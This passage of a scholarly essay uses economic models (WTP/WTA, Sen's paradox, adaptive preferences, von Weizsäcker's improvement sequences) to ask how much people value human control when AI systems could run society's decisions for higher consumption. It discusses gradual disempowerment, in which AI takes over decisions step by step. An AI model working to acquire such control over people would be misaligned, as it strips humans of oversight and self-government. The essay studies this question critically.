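The disagreement still matters, because the narrow sense leaves a planner free to weigh some people more than others. Kaplow and Shavell wrote in 2000 that they don't formally limit how a welfarist may do this. She could even give more to Joe because he is tall, though they add that this would go against the spirit of their arguments. In the divided population, those with a β of 0.3 lose about twice as much from living in A as the others gain, so a planner who gave the others' utilities slightly more than twice the weight would choose A. She would never overrule a unanimous preference, and within that society her score would depend only on utilities. The theorem rules out a separate agency term but allows these weights,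 even though it would be hard to justify them except by the importance of control.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970) found a conflict between rights and the Pareto principle thirty years before the theorem, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. His proof requires only that at least two people each have the final say over something that is their own business, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly. It does not require continuity or a good that everyone wants more of.

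Sen imagines a society of two people, Prude and Lewd, with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would rather not read it, but he most dislikes the thought of Lewd enjoying it. Lewd would like to read it, but would get more enjoyment from Prude's embarrassment at having to read it.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
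| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, the decision is Lewd's, and he would read it. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, the decision is Prude's, and he would not. Respecting their liberty therefore means ranking Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it. The combined ranking is circular, so no state is best.

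Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further and held that rights always come first, so society chooses only among the options that remain after people have exercised their rights. Kaplow and Shavell treat conflicts between rights and the Pareto principle as a reason to give rights no independent weight.

The paradox shows how a unanimous preference for B might count for less than it seems to. Suppose each resident's β of 0.3 combines 1.3 for having a say herself with minus 1.0 for her neighbours having one, which she dislikes. Everyone prefers B because it silences everyone else. A planner who disregards the wish to silence others will score A at 5.91 and choose it, just as the planner who added 1.0 for control did. She too violates the Pareto principle, but it is much harder to say that she should have deferred to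 a unanimous preference that depends on that wish.

A welfarist might hope to avoid the paradox by counting people's preferences for rights in the same way as tastes for fairness. Suppose Prude's utility is 3 if nobody reads the book, 2 if he reads it and 1 if Lewd does. Now suppose he also hates other people deciding what he reads, which lowers his utility by 1.5, to 0.5, if society makes him read the book. He would then rather Lewd read it. The two men no longer agree on anything that conflicts with their rights, so the social ranking is no longer circular.

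If the loss were only 0.5, Prude would still prefer reading the book to letting Lewd have it, and the conflict would remain. So preferences for rights remove the conflict only when at least one of the two cares more about his own rights than about the other man's reading. These cases don't refute Sen's proof, because it allows people to have any preferences, including preferences about rights. A welfarist can reply that most people are not this intent on meddling. That may well be true, but each person's liberty would then depend on what other people happen to want.

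On some conceptions of freedom, this dependence is itself what makes people unfree. Republicans such as the philosopher Philip Pettit hold that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. The rulers of B have this power over everyone. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* formalizes republican freedom and finds it similar enough to Sen's condition to lead to the same paradox. It also argues that republicans can't easily escape the paradox by assuming that people have milder preferences.

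Chang would let Prude give up his right not to read the book in exchange for Lewd's promise not to read it. Nobody's liberty suffers, because both agreed. But Prude accepts only because Lewd could otherwise read the book, so whether Prude reading it is better than nobody reading it depends on whether Lewd could read it. Kaplow and Shavell find it absurd for a moral ranking of two states to depend on what other options are available. Chang thinks this dependence follows naturally from treating rights as something people can bargain with. He counts only options that people are entitled to, so a population that accepted B because its future rulers threatened something worse would not have waived its rights.

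### One ranking for each person

All these arguments assume that each person has a single ranking of every possible state. The 2001 theorem gives each person one utility function, which covers worlds with and without control and stays the same whichever world the person lives in. This assumption is harmless when comparing two liability rules for car accidents, since nobody expects the rule to change what people want. It is much less safe when one of the states would reshape people's lives, because that might also change what they want.

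Suppose people have a β of 1.5 while they live in A, but it falls to 0.3 after some years in B. They all prefer A by 0.40 while living in A, and B by 0.80 after those years in B. A planner who chooses either one overrides the unanimous preference these same people have when they live in the other. The Pareto principle can't settle the matter, because it doesn't specify which of a person's two rankings to use.

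The proof fails at its first step, which requires a world without control in which everyone has the same utility as in A. That world offers about 448 units of consumption by the ranking people have in A, and about 135 by the ranking they have in B. World B offers 300, so everyone is worse off there than in A by the first ranking and better off by the second. Comparing the 6.11 they score in A with the 5.70 they score in B doesn't help, because it assumes a common scale for a person's welfare before and after her preferences change.

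The problem arises only if the change is large enough to reverse the ranking. If β fell from 1.5 to 1.2, people would prefer A in both worlds, and a planner who chose B would overrule them by either standard. Likewise, if β were 0.3 in both worlds, the case against adding 1.0 for control would be as strong as before.

In 1999 Kaplow and Shavell assumed for convenience that people fully understand how each situation would affect their well-being. They wrote that if people are mistaken, the argument applies to their actual well-being instead of their mistaken preferences. This deals with errors, but a resident of B who has stopped caring about control isn't necessarily mistaken. She may remember A well, know exactly what she gave up, and not want it back.

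## What people would pay for control, and what choices fail to show

Even if nobody's preferences ever changed, an economist would still have to find out how much people care about control. If everyone's weight on control, β, is 1.5, a measure based on preferences should rank world A first, but nobody can observe β directly. Economists estimate such weights from people's choices or from what people say they would pay or accept, and both methods can produce large errors when used to value control.

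### Two prices for the same control

Willingness to pay (WTP) has a counterpart in willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take as compensation for losing something. The formula with control in it, u = ln c + βa, yields both prices. A person without control would pay up to the amount p that leaves her exactly as well off as before:

ln(c − p) + β = ln c, so WTP = c(1 − e^−β)

A person with control would give it up for the extra consumption that makes up for the loss, such as the rise from 100 to about 448 units at a β of 1.5:

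WTA = c(e^β − 1)

For someone who consumes 100 units, the prices are as follows.

| Weight on control (β) | WTP | WTA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 348 |
| 3 | 95 | 1,909 |

The amount a person would accept to give something up (WTA) is always e^β times the amount she would pay to get it (WTP), where β measures how much it matters to her. The two amounts are therefore nearly equal for things that matter little and very different for things that matter a lot. Her wealth limits what she can pay, but not what she can ask for.

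Many economists used to assume that the two prices would be close for most goods. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the gap depends on people's income and can be larger when a good has fewer substitutes. Someone who sells her coffee mug can replace it with the money, so she has little reason to ask for much more than the shop price, but a resident of B can't use her extra 200 units to buy a vote that counts.

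Shogren, Shin and colleagues tested this explanation with experimental auctions in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1994). The prices people would pay and accept converged for candy bars and coffee mugs, but even after repeated trading they stayed apart for a reduction in health risk, which has no close substitute.

Substitution may not explain the whole gap. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* reports that WTA usually exceeds WTP by much more than economists expect, even for ordinary goods like mugs. People may dislike losing what they have, or the design of the experiments may inflate what they ask for. An economist who asked residents of A what they would accept to give up their control might get a figure that partly reflects a general reluctance to part with things.

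Which price applies depends on who starts with the right to control. If people have the right to govern themselves, anyone who wants to rule them must buy that right for 348 units per person. If the rulers have the right, people must buy it from them, and those who consume 100 units can offer at most 78. Suppose rule by AI systems would produce an extra 200 units per person. That wouldn't be enough for the rulers to buy control from people who had it. If the rulers had control and kept the extra 200, people couldn't afford to buy it from them either. Control would stay with whoever started with it, although people's preferences are the same in both cases.

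People who lack control can offer so little for it partly because they are poor. In world B the extra 200 goes to the residents. Someone with 300 units and a β of 1.5 would pay up to 233 for control, so she would give up the 200 to live in A.

An economist can recommend the wrong world if she measures the value of control by what people would pay to keep it. Suppose residents of A would pay 78 units to keep control and would gain 200 units by moving to B. She subtracts 78 from 200 and recommends the move, although it would make every resident worse off. Kaplow and Shavell found the same fault in principles of fairness. If she had asked what residents would accept for losing control, they would have answered 348, and she would have recommended staying in A.

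This mistake is likely. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Public Goods* notes that researchers have mostly asked about WTP, even where WTA is more appropriate because people already have a right to the good. They did so because large differences between the two measures had raised doubts about such surveys.

### When no growth is enough

The logarithm has no upper limit, so in this formula enough consumption always makes up for losing control. Other common utility functions do have an upper limit. Suppose utility from consumption is −1/c, in units that make a person's present consumption 1. Her utility rises from −1 towards 0 as she gets richer, but never reaches 0. With control, she has −1 + β. Without it, she is as well off only if her consumption rises to a level c′ at which

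−1/c′ = −1 + β, so c′ = 1/(1 − β)

At a β of 0.5, her consumption has to double, and at 0.9 it has to rise tenfold. At a β of 1 or more, no amount of consumption is enough, because her utility is already at least 0 and consumption alone can't raise utility to 0.

Someone can have preferences like these without seeming fanatical. With a β of 1, she would pay at most half her consumption to gain control, but she would not give it up for any sum. The table shows how little an economist can infer about WTA from WTP alone.

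| Share of consumption she would pay for control | Rise in consumption that makes up for losing control, if utility is ln c | The same, if utility is −1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 12.5% |
| 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 67% | 200% |
| 50% | 100% | No rise is enough |

Suppose someone would pay 40 percent of her consumption for control. If her utility is logarithmic, she would still prefer to move to world B, where consumption is three times as high. If her utility is −1/c, where c is consumption, she would be indifferent. To tell these cases apart, an economist would have to know how much people would enjoy levels of consumption that most of them have never had.

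*Loss of Substitutability* finds more generally that in standard theory, a person may demand infinite compensation for losing something she cannot fully replace. In a model of loss aversion, the amount stays finite. So refusing to sell control at any price need not be a psychological quirk.

If people's preferences have the second shape and β is large enough, a welfarist needs no separate agency term to reject every version of B, however much it offers. Critics of welfarism sometimes suppose that rich enough rulers could make B acceptable under any measure based on preferences. That holds for the logarithm but not for preference measures in general.

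Under the −1/c formula, the compensation people need for giving up control rises as they get richer, and no amount is enough once c reaches 1/β. At a β of 0.5, a person who consumes a tenth of a unit would give up control for about 5 percent more consumption, while one who consumes 2 units would refuse any offer. It seems plausible that poor people would accept less to give up control. But the formula also implies that someone with 10 units would refuse any sum to give up anything with a weight of 0.1, which could be a fairly minor pleasure. An economist who finds this hard to believe has a reason to doubt that the formula holds at very high levels of consumption.

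### Why markets miss control over society

Economists often prefer to study people's choices rather than their survey answers, because people give up nothing by answering a survey. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, sets out three premises that the economist Douglas Bernheim found behind this preference: people are the best judges of their own well-being, their judgements follow coherent and stable preferences, and they choose in line with those preferences. Sunstein doubts that these always hold, because people make mistakes. Even when all three hold, choices can mislead about how much people value control over society.

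To see why, let a be the average share of decisions that people in the society keep, so that it can now fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a person hands over her decisions to AI systems, her consumption rises from 100 to 300 units, which adds 1.10 to her utility. It also lowers a by 1/N, where N is the number of people, which takes 1.5/N from her utility. In a society of a million people, that loss is 0.0000015. Her gain exceeds her loss whatever the others do, so she hands over her decisions.

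Everyone else reasons the same way, so they all end up with 300 units and no control. Their utility is 5.70, compared with 6.11 when they kept their decisions, so each is worse off by 0.40 even though nobody made a mistake. Someone living alone would have kept control, because the loss of 1.5 from giving it up is more than the gain of 1.10. Even with only two people, each bears only half the loss, 0.75, so both hand over their decisions.

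Everyone in this market sold control for a gain of 1.10, which shows only that β/N is below 1.10. In a society of a million, they would have sold at any β up to about 1.1 million, so their choices don't show that they care little about control.

Market choices are better evidence of how much people value control over their own lives. If each person got 1.2 of the 1.5 from making her own decisions and only 0.3 from the average, she would refuse to hand those decisions over, and the economist would correctly infer that she cared about making them. So data on which tasks people delegate to AI could be good evidence of how much they value personal control, but almost no evidence of how much they value collective control.

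Economists would treat this problem like pollution, because each person who hands over her decisions slightly harms everyone else, an effect they call an externality. Governments could respond with a tax. A tax of 200 units on handing over decisions would remove the gain from doing so, and people would keep making their own. A vote would also work, because a resident voting on a rule for everyone compares 5.70 with 6.11, whereas in the market she compares 300 units with 100 and her choice hardly affects control.

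Voters could also choose something in between. If consumption rises in proportion to the share of decisions that people hand over, they would do best to hand over a sixth. Everyone would then consume about 133 units and have a utility of 6.14, slightly more than in A.

This is a good answer for the welfare measure. The loss of 0.40 comes entirely from people's own preferences, so a welfarist can count it and recommend the tax without a separate agency term. The example refutes only the cruder claim that people who hand decisions to AI must not mind losing control.

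A polluted country can wait until the damage is obvious and then pass a law, but people who have handed over most of their decisions may no longer be able to vote for the tax. If AI systems earn most of the income, as in the mechanism *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, citizens will also have less leverage over the state. They would need to act while they still have control, before they can see from the market what they are losing. So in practice the government would have to estimate β from experiments and surveys.

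### Experiments on personal control

Laboratory experiments show that some people will pay to keep control over what happens to them. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose between a bet that paid if they answered a quiz question correctly and one that paid if a partner answered a different question correctly. The researchers had first asked them how likely each answer was to be right, so they could separate a wish for control from overconfidence. Given those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions if they had only wanted to maximise their expected earnings, but they did so in 64.9 percent. On average, they were willing to sacrifice 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

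Individual premiums varied widely around the average. In the working paper of the same title, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) reported that the most common premium was zero. More than a quarter of participants had a positive premium, and some preferred to leave the outcome to their partner. The bets paid $20, and most participants were students at the University of Delaware. Participants also saw their own probability estimates while they chose, which may have made it embarrassing to pay for control. In a separate condition without these estimates, participants bet on themselves more often.

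If people would give up 8 to 15 percent of all their consumption for control, the log formula would imply a β of about 0.08 to 0.16, far below the 1.10 at which they start to prefer A. But the experiment gives no reason to apply that percentage to all consumption. It supports including β in the formula, because it shows that control can matter to people apart from its results. Participants' choices affected only their own payoffs, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much people value control over their society.

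People seem to like control over AI as well. In *Controllable Complementarity*, a 2025 experiment, participants worked with an AI partner in a game. Other things being equal, they strongly preferred a partner whose behaviour they could adjust over one with hidden settings. Because performance was held constant, the experiment does not show how much worse a controllable partner could perform before people gave it up.

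### What people would want in exchange for elections

*Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) comes much closer to the choice between A and B. In an online survey in late 2021 and early 2022, about 2,000 people each in Brazil, France and the United States chose between pairs of imaginary societies and rated each one. The societies differed at random in the respondent's own income, average income, free elections, public health insurance, inequality, and whether effort or connections helped people get ahead. Because respondents chose whole societies, the collective-action problem didn't affect their answers.

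Free elections mattered most in all three countries. Respondents in Brazil and France were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose a society if it had them, and respondents in the United States were more than 50 points more likely. To accept a society without them, the average respondent would need extra personal income equal to 168 percent of the national average in Brazil, 236 percent in France and 219 percent in the United States. This is compensation for going without elections, so it corresponds to willingness to accept (WTA), although Adserà and colleagues call it willingness to pay.

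World B offers an extra 200 percent, close to these prices. Taken at face value, the prices imply a β of about 1.0 in Brazil and 1.2 in the other two countries, on either side of the threshold of 1.10. The margins of error include 200 percent in every country.

But these figures go far beyond the incomes respondents saw. Personal incomes in the survey ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, and nobody rated a society in which they earned three times as much. Adserà and colleagues divided the effect of elections by the effect of income, which treats each extra unit of income as worth the same. If ratings rise in proportion to utility, and utility is logarithmic, this ratio is roughly β, so β is between 1.7 and 2.4. People would then need about 440 percent more income in Brazil, 800 percent more in the United States and 960 percent more in France. If utility is −1/c, with average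 income set to 1 in each country, no rise would be enough in any of them. The same answers can therefore mean that people would need close to what B offers, that they would need several times more, or that no income would be enough.

A comparison across countries gives some support to the logarithm. Adjusted for purchasing power, average income is more than three times as high in France as in Brazil, and almost five times as high in the United States. If people in all three countries cared equally about elections and their utility were −1/c, the compensation as a share of income should differ by similar factors, but it is only 1.3 to 1.4 times as high in the two richer countries. This is weak evidence, because people in different countries may not care equally about elections.

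Adserà and colleagues also estimated that about three quarters of individual respondents would choose a democracy over an otherwise identical society without elections. A majority would give up elections only if incomes rose by about 400 percent in Brazil and France or 500 percent in the United States. By that estimate, most people would reject world B, although the figures again depend on extrapolating from small differences in income.

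This is probably the best available evidence that people highly value collective control, but it doesn't isolate how much they value control for itself. Someone who imagines a country without free elections is likely to think of censorship, corruption and political prisoners, and may want a lot of money to live there for those reasons alone. World B is, by assumption, safe and generous, so its residents might ask for less money. But they also lose more than free elections, since they stop running their firms and associations.

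### Surveys about AI

Recent surveys about AI mostly measure what people want without measuring what they would give up for it. The AI Policy Institute ran and published its own poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), of 1,007 likely American voters from opt-in online panels. In it, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Neither question mentioned giving anything up, so someone with a β of 0.3 could agree as readily as someone with a β of 3.

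Answers to other questions in the same poll depended on the alternatives offered. Support for banning local data centres was 57 percent when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but 38 percent when it was data centres with guardrails. Support for an off switch might similarly fall if the question mentioned lower incomes.

Public opinion has also moved against AI at least once. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and about as many again in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Across several kinds of decisions, the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18 to 26 percent, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent. The survey distinguished between AI that assists, AI that decides while humans can step in, and AI that decides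 alone. It therefore describes degrees of control better than most surveys do, but it doesn't measure what people would pay for control either.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment on the use of AI for taxes, welfare and bail decisions, comes closer to testing the trade-off between efficiency and control. When people read about the efficiency gains, they trusted government more but felt less in control. So people can notice that they are losing control even when they hear only about the benefits. But how much control they feel they have doesn't show how much they would pay for it.

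One recent study that includes prices, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), asked 289 American adults who had used AI about everyday tasks, from booking travel to coping with distress. The university researchers recruited them through their own networks and the survey platform Prolific. In 15 percent of answers, people wanted AI to do the entire task, and in 16 percent they wanted it to do none of it. They most wanted to delegate travel and communication, and least wanted to delegate emotional support. The median amount they would pay for a one-time automated service was $10, and 29 percent of answers were zero.

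These are prices for handing a task over, so they don't measure the value of keeping control. Someone may offer nothing for an automated travel agent because she enjoys planning trips, or because she thinks it would book the wrong flight. When people described how AI should help, many wanted to approve important steps themselves, but only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. The tasks also concern a person's own life, and market choices already reveal how people value that kind of control fairly well.

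Surveys of policy preferences deal with society as a whole. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used the same method as the study of democracy to ask people in seven countries about innovation versus safety, public oversight versus self-regulation by companies, and national versus international rules. This method can measure how much people care about one feature of AI policy relative to another. To find β, researchers would also have to vary the respondent's income and whether people or AI systems make society's decisions.

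No published study appears to have directly estimated what people would accept in exchange for giving up human control over AI. The nearest is an experiment registered as *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers in Germany and at Harvard planned to run with about 1,500 American adults in May 2026. Respondents consider either AI judges or autonomous weapons, acting either alone or under human oversight. They are asked how well the AI would have to perform, how equally it would have to treat people, and how much money it would have to save before they would accept it. If people demand larger savings when the AI acts alone, the difference is the price they put on human oversight. That price would apply to only one kind of decision, though. People who would accept an AI judge for a large saving might still refuse to let AI run everything else.

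## Preferences that adapt to having less control

Most of the people in these surveys and experiments still had the control that researchers asked them about. Respondents in Brazil, France and the United States placed a high value on free elections, but they live in countries that hold them. An economist who asked the same questions in world B, twenty years after people there had lost control, might get much lower values. If their weight on control, β, had fallen from 1.5 to 0.3, everyone in each world would support their own world. The Pareto theorem can't settle that conflict because it assumes fixed preferences.

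This is a problem for the reply that people who value control will show it. The residents of B show that they hardly value control, but they stopped valuing it because they lost it. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when they have shifted to fit the options a person has.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the classic account in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and he doesn't want them. An economist who counts only satisfied wants would conclude that the fox loses nothing by going without. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them, so his lack of desire can't justify keeping them from him.

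Elster accepts some of the ways people learn to want what they can get. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately train themselves to want less, which Elster calls character planning. The fox's preference, by contrast, changes through a causal process that he doesn't notice and that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster also separates adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and settled on the city has learned what suits her, and she would probably keep her preference if she could move again, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse once the option returns.

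An economist who measured β in B would get 0.3 both from a resident who had calmly decided to stop caring about politics and from one who had stopped thinking about it. To tell adaptation from learning, the economist would have to give people control back for a while and see whether β rose again.

Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on their desires understates their deprivation. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Indian widows were among the most deprived people in the country, yet fewer than 3 percent of the widows surveyed said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of the widowers. The survey shows that people's reports about themselves can adapt, which isn't quite the same as showing that their preferences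 do.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes such preferences more directly in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One Indian woman in the book stayed for years with a husband who beat her, because she thought that abuse, though painful, was part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum doesn't think a preference is bad just because of how it formed. A child who wants to fly like a bird soon stops wanting to, and nobody regards this as a loss. She argues instead that every society should secure certain central capabilities for its members, whether or not they currently want them. These include control over one's political and material environment, so Nussbaum would reject B however content its residents were.

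Sen's and Nussbaum's cases are persuasive in large part because they involve hunger, illness and violence, which no longer exist in B. If B's residents have adapted to anything, they have adapted only to a lack of control, so someone who feels sure that the abused wife is badly off may feel much less sure that B's residents are.

### When it is reasonable to adapt

Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that adapting can be reasonable. Because people have limited time and energy, it is often sensible for them to want things they can get. Bruckner sees no reason to dismiss a preference because of how it arose if the person would endorse it after thinking about it. A resident of B who remembers elections, has thought about them and doesn't miss them would pass this test.

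Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that adaptation in itself makes no difference to how much weight a preference deserves. When an adaptive preference deserves less weight, it is because of some other fault, which would count equally against a preference that had never adapted. On this view, the critic of B has to identify that other fault.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argues that women who seem to accept their own deprivation are often making the best of a few bad options. She worries that outsiders who conclude that these women can't choose for themselves insult them and may feel entitled to overrule them. Khader keeps the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that conflict with people's basic flourishing, that they formed under bad conditions, and that they would probably give up under better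 ones. To apply this definition to B, one would first have to decide that control is part of basic flourishing, which is close to the question in dispute.

These replies defeat a quick argument against B, that losing control made β fall and so the true β is still 1.5. But they also apply to A, whose residents grew up with control and may have adapted to having it. Where a preference came from therefore doesn't settle which of the two numbers to use.

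### Comparing people before and after

Kaplow and Shavell accept that laws can change people's tastes, and treat this as one more effect of policy on well-being. An economist would then compare how well off people are in A, given the preferences they have there, with how well off they are in B, given the preferences they acquire there.

The formula from the running example, u = ln c + βa, gives 6.11 in A and 5.70 in B, so A seems better. But one could also write the formula so that people lose something when they lack control:

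u = ln c − β(1 − a)

World A now scores 4.61, because its residents lack nothing. World B scores 5.70 − 0.3 = 5.40, so B seems better. For anyone whose β stays the same, the two formulas differ only by a constant, so they imply the same choices. No data on what people choose or would pay can show which is right.

When someone stops caring about control, the first formula implies that she enjoys it less, as if control were a pleasure, while the second implies that she suffers less from lacking it, as if the lack were a pain. Kaplow and Shavell could look for evidence on how people in the two worlds feel, which would fit their view that a taste matters because of the feelings behind it, but an economist who relies on preferences alone has no further evidence to consult.

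### A ranking built from small improvements

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares this problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks economists have kept assuming that preferences are fixed because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what its members want. His solution is to study how preferences change. If they change in a certain regular way, he can still rank states of the world, with almost no comparison between one set of preferences and another.

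His theory is about a consumer whose preferences depend on what she has consumed in the past, so applying it to control over institutions extends it. Let x and y be two states, and let ρ(x) be the preferences people end up with if they stay in x. Preferences are adaptive, in his sense, if the following holds for every x and y:

If people with preferences ρ(x) prefer y to x, then people with preferences ρ(y) also prefer y to x.

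Under this definition, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after she moves there. The definition also allows Berliners to prefer Berlin while Parisians prefer Paris.

In an earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), von Weizsäcker sees a close relation between his use of "adaptive preferences" and Elster's. Both describe people who come to favour the state they are in. But Elster's definition depends on how a preference changed, and he regards the result as suspect. Because von Weizsäcker's definition depends only on the direction of change, it covers habits, acquired tastes and deliberate self-training, and even fixed preferences as a special case. In his view, adaptation is what makes welfare economics possible when preferences change.

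He then defines an improvement sequence as a series of states in which people prefer each state to the one before it, judging by the preferences they acquired in that earlier state. In the simplest version of his model, people adapt fully to each state before the next change.

Such a sequence would be worthless as a sign of progress if it could lead people back to where they started. His first theorem shows that this can't happen if preferences are adaptive and meet some further conditions. The general proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a special case. Suppose one can measure utility so that people in any state x are at least as well off with the preferences ρ(x) as with any others. For a sequence that runs from x₀ to x_T, this gives

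U(x₀; ρ(x₀)) < U(x₁; ρ(x₀)) ≤ U(x₁; ρ(x₁)) < U(x₂; ρ(x₁)) ≤ … ≤ U(x_T; ρ(x_T))

Each "<" holds because people approve of the step, and each "≤" holds because adapting to a state never lowers their utility in it. Utility is higher at the end than at the start, so the last state can't be the same as the first.

Without the further conditions, the theorem fails. Von Weizsäcker shows this with three options.

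| People who have adapted to | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | X | Z |
| Y | Z | Y | X |
| Z | X | Z | Y |

These preferences are adaptive, but people would willingly go from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z back to X. To exclude such cases, he assumes that the options vary by degree, that preferences are continuous, and that people always want more of each good. He also assumes that if two people have different preferences, the curves joining the options each likes exactly as much as a given option cross only at that option. With more than two goods, he also needs to assume, roughly, that people can always reach an improvement directly.

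In the second theorem, the ranking is a function V(x) that stays the same while preferences change. It exists if improvement sequences never form a cycle and if the choices people settle on at given prices don't depend on the preferences they started with. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. V also describes people's choices after their tastes have settled, so economists could in principle estimate it from data.

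To treat V as a measure of progress, von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people prefer following an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their preferences will change along the way. He considers this a weak assumption, and it is the only place where he compares different preferences.

### From A to B in four steps

To apply this to the two worlds, let control a again take any value between 0 and 1, and let people's weight on control depend on how much of it they are used to:

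β = 0.3 + 1.2a

This gives 1.5 in A and 0.3 in B. These preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, because people who have lost some control care less about the loss than they did before it happened.

The residents of A would refuse a direct move to B, because the extra consumption would add 1.10 to their utility but the loss of control would subtract 1.50. Now suppose they lose control a quarter at a time, and adapt after each step.

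| Step | Control after the step | Consumption after the step | β when people decide | Gain from consumption | Loss from control | Utility by the preferences people had in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (A) | 1 | 100 | – | – | – | 6.11 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 147 | 1.5 | 0.385 | 0.375 | 6.12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 201 | 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.300 | 6.05 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 255 | 0.9 | 0.238 | 0.225 | 5.92 |
| 4 (B) | 0 | 300 | 0.6 | 0.163 | 0.150 | 5.70 |

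People approve of every step by the preferences they have at the time, and they end up in B. B is therefore progress over A by von Weizsäcker's criterion, even though only the first step was an improvement by their original preferences.

If people reach B in n equal steps, their losses add up to 0.9 + 0.6/n, so B needs to offer less the more gradually they get there.

| Number of equal steps | Consumption B must offer |
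|---|---|
| 1 | 448 |
| 2 | 332 |
| 3 | 300.4 |
| 4 | 286 |
| Very many | 246 |

World B offers 300, which is just too little for three steps and enough for four. With very many steps, the total loss approaches 0.9, the average of β between 1.5 and 0.3. This gives the ranking for the example:

V = ln c + 0.3a + 0.6a²

World A has a V of 5.51 and world B a V of 5.70.

These steps can happen without anyone designing them. In the earlier example of a vote on how many decisions to hand over to AI systems, consumption rose in proportion to the share handed over, and voters with a β of 1.5 handed over a sixth, which looked like a sensible compromise. Once they have adapted, their β falls to 1.3, and they raise the share to 27 percent at the next vote. If they keep adapting and voting, the eighth vote hands over all the remaining decisions. They get what they want each time, and von Weizsäcker counts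 changes that people choose within a fixed budget as improvements.

### What a defender and a critic would conclude

A defender of the criterion could argue that if economists instead always deferred to people's current preferences, they would advise the residents of both worlds to "stay put, wherever you are", in von Weizsäcker's phrase. This would protect A, but it would also protect every society whose members had adapted to servitude.

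The criterion doesn't always favour consumption either. Suppose B offers only 200 units. Its residents would refuse a direct return to A, because they would lose 0.69 from consumption and gain only 0.30 from control. But if they could regain control a third at a time, on suitable terms, they would approve of each step, and no series of approved steps would lead from A to B. The criterion then ranks A first, although everyone in B prefers B. Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that people in such cases may get stuck with only the best of the options close to them. So the defender can agree with Sen and Nussbaum that contented people may be missing something, without needing a list of capabilities to explain why.

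The critic would point out that the 1.50 that people in A would lose shrinks to 0.9 because each later portion of control is valued by people who have already lost the earlier ones. The 0.6 difference comes from the loss itself, and nobody in A agreed to disregard it. She could add that this gives power to whoever sets the pace, since rulers who know that people will refuse B as a whole can offer it in quarters. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar path without any such plan, in which AI systems take over one job after another.

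Her best objection is to the Improvement Axiom. A resident of A who knew only that she would be offered a series of improvements might well accept. If she also knew that the series ended in B, she would be choosing between 6.11 in A and 5.70 in B by her own preferences, and it is hard to see why she would agree to start. She might take the first step and then want a constitution that forbade the second. Von Weizsäcker realistically assumes that people usually don't know in detail how their preferences will change, but this means they accept the sequence partly out of ignorance.

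Christoph Vanberg (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds the axiom plausible for someone who learns to enjoy playing the piano, but not for someone who acquires a taste for alcohol or tobacco. He also points out that the axiom is about preferences between whole sequences, while V ranks single states. To get from one to the other, von Weizsäcker must also assume, without saying so, that if people prefer a sequence to staying put, its end is better than its beginning, even if they disagree when it begins.

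Vanberg's main objection is that the ranking could justify coercion. If B is better than A, people who refuse to move directly to B are mistaken about their interests. A government that relied on V could then impose B on them at once, as a parent might force a child to practise the piano. In the example, everyone would object at the time but be glad of it some years later.

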